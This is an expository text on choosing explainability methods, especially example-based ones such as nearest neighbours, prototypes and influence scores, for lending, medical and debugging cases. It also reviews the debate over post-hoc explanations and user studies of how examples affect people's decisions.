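A method's requirements can rule it out even when people disagree about what its scores mean. For example, a lender can rule out TracIn if nobody saved the model's checkpoints during training. Arya and colleagues designed their 2019 taxonomy for this kind of choice, as a decision tree that leads from the explanation a person wants to an algorithm in IBM's library.

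### A decision tree for three people at a bank

The first question in the tree is whether the person wants one fixed explanation or a dialogue in which they can ask for more. The second is whether to explain the data or the model. If it is the model, the person chooses between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model, and then between explaining a finished model and using one that produces its own explanations or is simple enough to read. The last choice is the form of the explanation, which for one prediction of a finished model is either features or examples (called "samples" in the tree).

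Arya and colleagues illustrate the tree with a bank that wants to keep its existing mixture of models and business rules.

| Person | What they want to know | Form | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Whether the recommendation to approve Alice is justified | Samples | ProtoDash, which finds similar approved applicants |
| Bob, a refused applicant | What he could change to get a loan | Features | CEM, which finds what must be present in or absent from his application for the decision to stand |
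| Executive | Whether the model's recommendations are generally reasonable | Surrogate | ProfWeight, which uses the complex model to improve a simple one |

If past loan officers had written down their reasons, the officer could instead use TED, which learns to predict a reason along with each decision.

The tree offers examples only to the loan officer. Leaving them out seems right for Bob, who would otherwise have to compare himself with an approved applicant and guess which differences mattered. It is less clearly right for the executive, because B and E in the loan data would give a quick idea of what the model refuses and approves. For a whole model, the tree offers only surrogates, visualisations and directly readable models. The tree also puts similar and influential training cases under the same heading, so a loan officer can't use it to choose between D, the nearest case, and C,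 the most influential one.

The tree has had some practical use. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes a financial institution whose data scientists wanted to know which features matter most to a model in general, which features drove a particular decision, what small change would alter that decision, and whether similar inputs get the same decision. The last question led them to ProtoDash. The library had methods for all four questions, but it had also inspired some of them, so the match is weak evidence that these are the questions people most need to ask. None of the four questions concerns the effect of the training data.

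### Access requirements

The tree has no question about what access the person has to the model. IBM's software does separate black-box from white-box methods, and it lists both CEM and ProfWeight as white-box. If the bank had bought its model and could only query it, following the tree would lead Bob and the executive to methods that the bank couldn't run in this software. ProtoDash would still work, and so would an alternative that Arya and colleagues mention for the executive, a program that learns short rules from the model's predictions.

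The model access a method needs can depend on the implementation as well as the method. Seldon's documentation for the Alibi library lists access in its main table, next to scope, data types and whether a method needs a training set. Besides black-box and white-box access, the table has a category for methods that need only predictions but assume the model is differentiable, meaning its output changes smoothly with its input. Alibi puts CEM in this category, whereas IBM's library treats it as white-box.

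Alibi's method for finding similar training cases compares loss gradients, so it requires white-box access and the training set. ProtoSelect appears in a separate table with no column for model access, because it doesn't need a model. Neither table has columns for checkpoints or the ability to retrain, so anyone considering the influence methods would have to add them.

### An order of elimination

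Combining the tree with these requirements gives four questions, which are easiest to ask in this order:

| Question | What the answer rules out |
|---|---|
| What access is there? | Without internals: distances between embeddings, gradient-based influence and most concept methods. Without training data: influence scores. Without the training procedure: retraining |
| Can training still change? | If not: prototype classifiers, concept bottlenecks and any method that needs checkpoints nobody saved |
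| Is the question about one decision or the whole model? | One decision: class prototypes and TCAV scores. The whole model: neighbours of a single query |
| Is it about resemblance or cause? | Resemblance: influence scores. Cause: neighbours, selected prototypes and matching text |

The first two questions rule out methods that can't run, and the last two rule out those that would answer a different question. Someone asking about "cause" needs an influence method if they want to know which training records led to a decision. If they want to know what in the applicant's file led to it, they need a concept-based method, a model that computes with prototypes, or a feature-scoring method, which is not example-based.

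The drawback of starting with access is that the person may be tempted to use a search for neighbours whatever the question was. This search works with almost any level of access, so it will often be the only method left after two steps. If no method passes all four steps, the person should ask for more access or accept that the question can't be answered for now.

The audience may narrow the list further. Jin and colleagues point out that two people can need different explanations of the same house-price estimate. A seller may want to know how to raise the price, while an estate agent may want to know why the estimate differs from her own. Jin and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a method directly from a stated need. They made cards showing twelve forms of explanation for tasks in health, safety, finance and education, and had 32 laypeople select and sort them. A developer could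 do the same with mock-ups of the remaining methods before writing any software.

### Three cases

Suppose a hospital plans to build its own model for grading knee X-rays. It has the images and diagnoses and hasn't started training, so the first two questions rule out almost no methods. A doctor looking at one patient's scan has a local question, because she wants to understand a single prediction. If she wants to compare the scan with earlier ones, the hospital can search the trained model's embeddings for similar scans. If she wants to know which features the model detected, a concept bottleneck can list a bone spur and let her correct that entry, provided the hospital has the resources to label the concepts.

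The hospital can also save checkpoints to prepare for future questions. The searchable images should probably exclude those of patients whose records the doctor has no right to see.

A lender that buys credit scores from another company through an API can submit applications and read the results, but it can't see the model's weights or training data, or change the training. It can therefore use only methods that work with predictions on its own files. For example, it can send 10,000 past applications to the API, store the scores, and then find the nearest case with the same or a different decision. It can also select prototypes of the applications that the model approves and refuses.

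These answers concern resemblance, so if an applicant asks which past loans led the model to refuse people like her, the lender can't find out. Even if the vendor released its data, a substitute model wouldn't answer her question, because it shows how similar models tend to behave. The lender could ask the vendor to run an influence method, ideally before signing the contract.

**A developer tracing bad training data.** A developer with a finished model, its data and its training code notices a strange error and wants to find its cause. The search starts from one prediction but may reveal a fault in the whole dataset. Influence scores for the error give a list of suspect training examples. These scores are preferably calculated from gradients scaled to equal length and from any saved checkpoints.

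Unlike the hospital's doctor or the lender, the developer can test the answer by removing the suspected training examples together, retraining a few times with different random seeds, and checking whether the error disappears. The influence scores therefore only need to be good enough to produce a shortlist.

### The dispute over timing

Some researchers would add a rule to the second question that important enough decisions should use only models that are explainable by design. The best-known advocate is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and co-author of the ProtoPNet paper. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes her central argument from 2019, that a separate explanation matching everything the model computes would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. She concludes that any explanation that differs from the model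 must be wrong somewhere. She also denies that models explainable by design have to be less accurate.

A competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO provides some support for the point about accuracy in lending. Arya and colleagues entered a model with two rules of three conditions each. It was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for the best models of any kind, and won first place for explainability.

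Rudin's main argument applies better to surrogates than to examples. ProfWeight produces a second model, whose outputs must differ from the first model's on some inputs. The statement "the model gives D a score of 0.36" is true, so error can only come from what the applicant infers from D, or from a search that measures similarity differently from the model. The argument applies better to influence estimates than to such examples, because influence estimates approximate the result of retraining and can be wrong.

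Hatherley and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate a model's reasoning. People rely on human experts whose stated reasons may not match how they reached their judgements. A doctor who can predict how a model's output would change with the input understands something about it, even if the explanation is partly false. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists with heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than with the black-box system alone. Specialists with explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

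This shows that post-hoc explanations can help, but the evidence concerns heatmaps. Hatherley and colleagues also report studies in which explanations increased automation bias or made teams perform worse. They conclude more broadly, and more persuasively, that the "black box problem" is several problems, and that information about a system's reliability and known failures may help a doctor justify a decision more than any account of the model's reasoning.

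Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, doubt that either approach guarantees faithfulness. Researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods that others later discredit. Models explainable by design usually constrain only some of their parts and leave the other layers opaque. Madsen and colleagues include prototype networks among these models. The noise attacks on ProtoPNet support this criticism, because they worked through the unconstrained backbone.

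Madsen and colleagues describe three other approaches. The first trains a model so that an existing explanation method becomes faithful to it. The second trains a model so that the faithfulness of an explanation is easy to measure. For example, a language model can learn to handle texts with missing words, so that deleting the words an explanation marks as important becomes a fair test. The third has the model explain itself, which they consider dangerous without solid evidence that the explanations are faithful. Their examples mostly concern feature scores. Among example-based methods, MAGIC comes closest to the second approach, because its careful control of training lets a developer compare each predicted effect with a matching retraining run.

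The dispute matters less for the hospital than it first appears. The hospital fully controls training and would lose little accuracy, so a model whose score is a sum of visible parts is the better starting point, because doctors can check and correct those parts. The hospital would still have to test whether each part means what its label or picture suggests. The lender with the API can only use post-hoc explanations, so banning them would in effect stop it from buying the model.

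### What one example can establish about a model

In the API case, a buyer who doesn't know what kind of function the vendor uses may learn nothing reliable even from a correct explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves this for several common methods.

Günther and colleagues start with the set of functions that the recipient considers possible. Learning the model's prediction for one input, x₀, narrows this set to the functions that give the same prediction there. An explanation may narrow it further, to functions for which that explanation would also be valid. They then consider a random sample of other inputs. They call the explanation informative if, with some positive probability, the functions that remain after the explanation can produce fewer combinations of outputs on the sample than those that remained after the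 prediction alone.

Whether a counterfactual is informative depends on what it guarantees. A strong counterfactual is the input closest to x₀, among all possible inputs, that gets a different decision. It is informative for all the function classes studied, because every input nearer to x₀ must get the same decision as x₀. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different decision. It is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth, because such functions can pass through the counterfactual and still take any values at the sampled points.

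The loan model makes the difference easy to see. The applicant has x = 1.2 and a score of 0.43, and the lender adds that the model refuses C, at x = −1. What the applicant learns depends on what she already knows:

| What the applicant knows about the model | What C's refusal adds |
|---|---|
| The score is θx | Nothing, because her own score already gives θ = 0.357 |
| The score is a + θx | The boundary lies between −1 and 1.2, and everyone below −1 is refused |
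| The score changes by at most 0.5 for each unit of x, and C's score is −0.36 | Everyone between about −1.71 and −0.29 is refused |
| The score is some continuous function of x | Nothing about anyone except C |

If the lender could instead guarantee that no refused input is closer than 0, she would know that the model approves everyone between 0 and 2.4.

Among example-based methods, the theorem applies most clearly to the nearest unlike neighbour. This neighbour is the closest case in a dataset, not the closest possible input, so it fits the definition of a weak counterfactual. Günther and colleagues don't discuss retrieved neighbours, but the same reasoning should apply to a similar case shown with the model's decision, since a flexible function can fit D and take any values elsewhere. Adding more examples doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

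The theorem doesn't cover influence scores, because it assumes an explanation depends only on the model's function and the input, while influence also depends on the training data and the parameters. It also doesn't cover summaries of the whole model or models that are explainable by design.

The definition of "informative" counts only possibilities that an explanation rules out with certainty. Someone who thinks most credit models' scores change gradually can still reasonably treat C as evidence about applicants near C. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to later work. They accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. They prove their results only for tabular data. A buyer can still act on the theorem by asking the vendor for the model type, or for a limit on how fast its score can change, and passing this information to applicants with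 the example.

### How examples affect people's decisions

Researchers run experiments to find out whether examples help people. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports an experiment with 320 laypeople. Each person saw an image, a classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group also saw the three training images with the predicted label that were closest to the image, as measured in a late layer of the network. Others saw heatmaps, and a control group saw nothing more. The images came from ImageNet, which has many everyday objects, or from a set of 120 dog breeds.

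| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: correct answers (%) | Dog breeds: correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Examples gave the best result on ImageNet and nearly the worst on dogs, probably because most people can see that a bird lacks a lorikeet's colours but can't tell two similar dog breeds apart. When the label was wrong, the neighbours often came from a breed that looked almost the same as the true one, and people accepted the mistake.

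The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the test images, half of which the researchers had altered to fool it. This penalises any explanation that makes people more willing to agree with it. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in practice, people shown neighbours got 82.9 per cent right on dogs, more than any other group and more than the 81.1 per cent achieved by automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold. The same examples can therefore help or harm depending on how often the model is wrong.

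Before every question, all participants, including the control group, saw three random training images that the classifier had correctly given the predicted label. The study therefore measures what the nearest images add to these random ones, and it may understate the benefit of showing examples compared with showing none.

A smaller ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers gave a similar result. They were correct 76.7 per cent of the time with neighbours and 68.0 per cent with GradCAM. Their expertise was in the methods, so the test is weak evidence of how well a vet would do with dogs or a radiologist with scans.

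#### Loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, studied a task closer to the running example. They asked 288 people, most with little lending experience, to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, and some saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and stated accuracy. The others also saw three nearest neighbours, feature scores, a rule or three generated counterfactuals. The search for neighbours used raw inputs, and the display included the model's prediction for each neighbour.

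The planned analysis found no significant differences in accuracy between these conditions. Each condition had about 48 people, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. In exploratory analyses, generated counterfactuals improved accuracy overall and made people more likely to follow correct predictions, but participants found them harder to understand than feature scores. Eleven people described the neighbours as easy to understand or a fast way to compare applications, and eleven said they lacked detail or were hard to trust.

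The evidence on over-reliance is mixed. Cau and Spano cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues on predicting income, in which people were more accurate with examples than with no AI when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, feature scores tended to increase over-reliance. But in an earlier study of stock trading by Cau and colleagues, when the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often with examples than with feature scores or rules. HIVE's participants, who saw prototypes, also accepted over half of the wrong predictions.

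#### Better decisions without a faithful explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deceptive reviews. Seeing two nearest neighbours improved people's decisions, but so did seeing heatmaps that highlighted words at random. An improvement in accuracy therefore can't show that an explanation is faithful. Random highlighting might, for instance, make people read more carefully or trust the prediction more. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what information they miss, then choosing explanations that supply it.

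How examples are presented also matters. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang and colleagues asked 330 people to estimate house prices or salaries from one to four similar cases with known values. One version added a "trace", which changes a similar case into the one being estimated, one attribute at a time, and shows how the model's prediction changes at each step. In one example, reducing a house's living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the predicted price by $76,800, and improving its condition then adds $2,800.

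People shown traces made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than people shown plain examples. Simpler adjustments, which assumed that prices change in a straight line, didn't clearly help. Two examples were better than one, but errors rose again between three and four. Every group saw examples, so the experiment can't show whether plain examples are better than none.

In an earlier round of interviews, some participants used plain examples to correct the model. They compared its predictions for similar houses with the actual prices, saw that the predictions were always too low, and raised their own estimates. This only works if the display includes both the predicted and actual prices.

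#### Classes without a user test

These experiments and the studies in earlier sections cover similar cases, prototypes for tree ensembles, prototype classifiers and the concepts found by ACE and CRAFT. The criticisms that MMD-critic selects have been tested only in a pilot with four people. Cau and Spano generated their counterfactuals, so their results may not apply to unlike neighbours from real data. For concept bottlenecks, Koh and colleagues simulated a doctor's corrections.

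None of these experiments showed influence scores to people, whether the scores came from a finished model, checkpoints or retraining. This matters little to a developer, who can check a suspect training example by retraining without it, but it matters more to a lender who wants to tell the applicant that C had the most influence on her approval. C lowered her score even though C's loan went well, and we can't tell from these results whether she would understand why.
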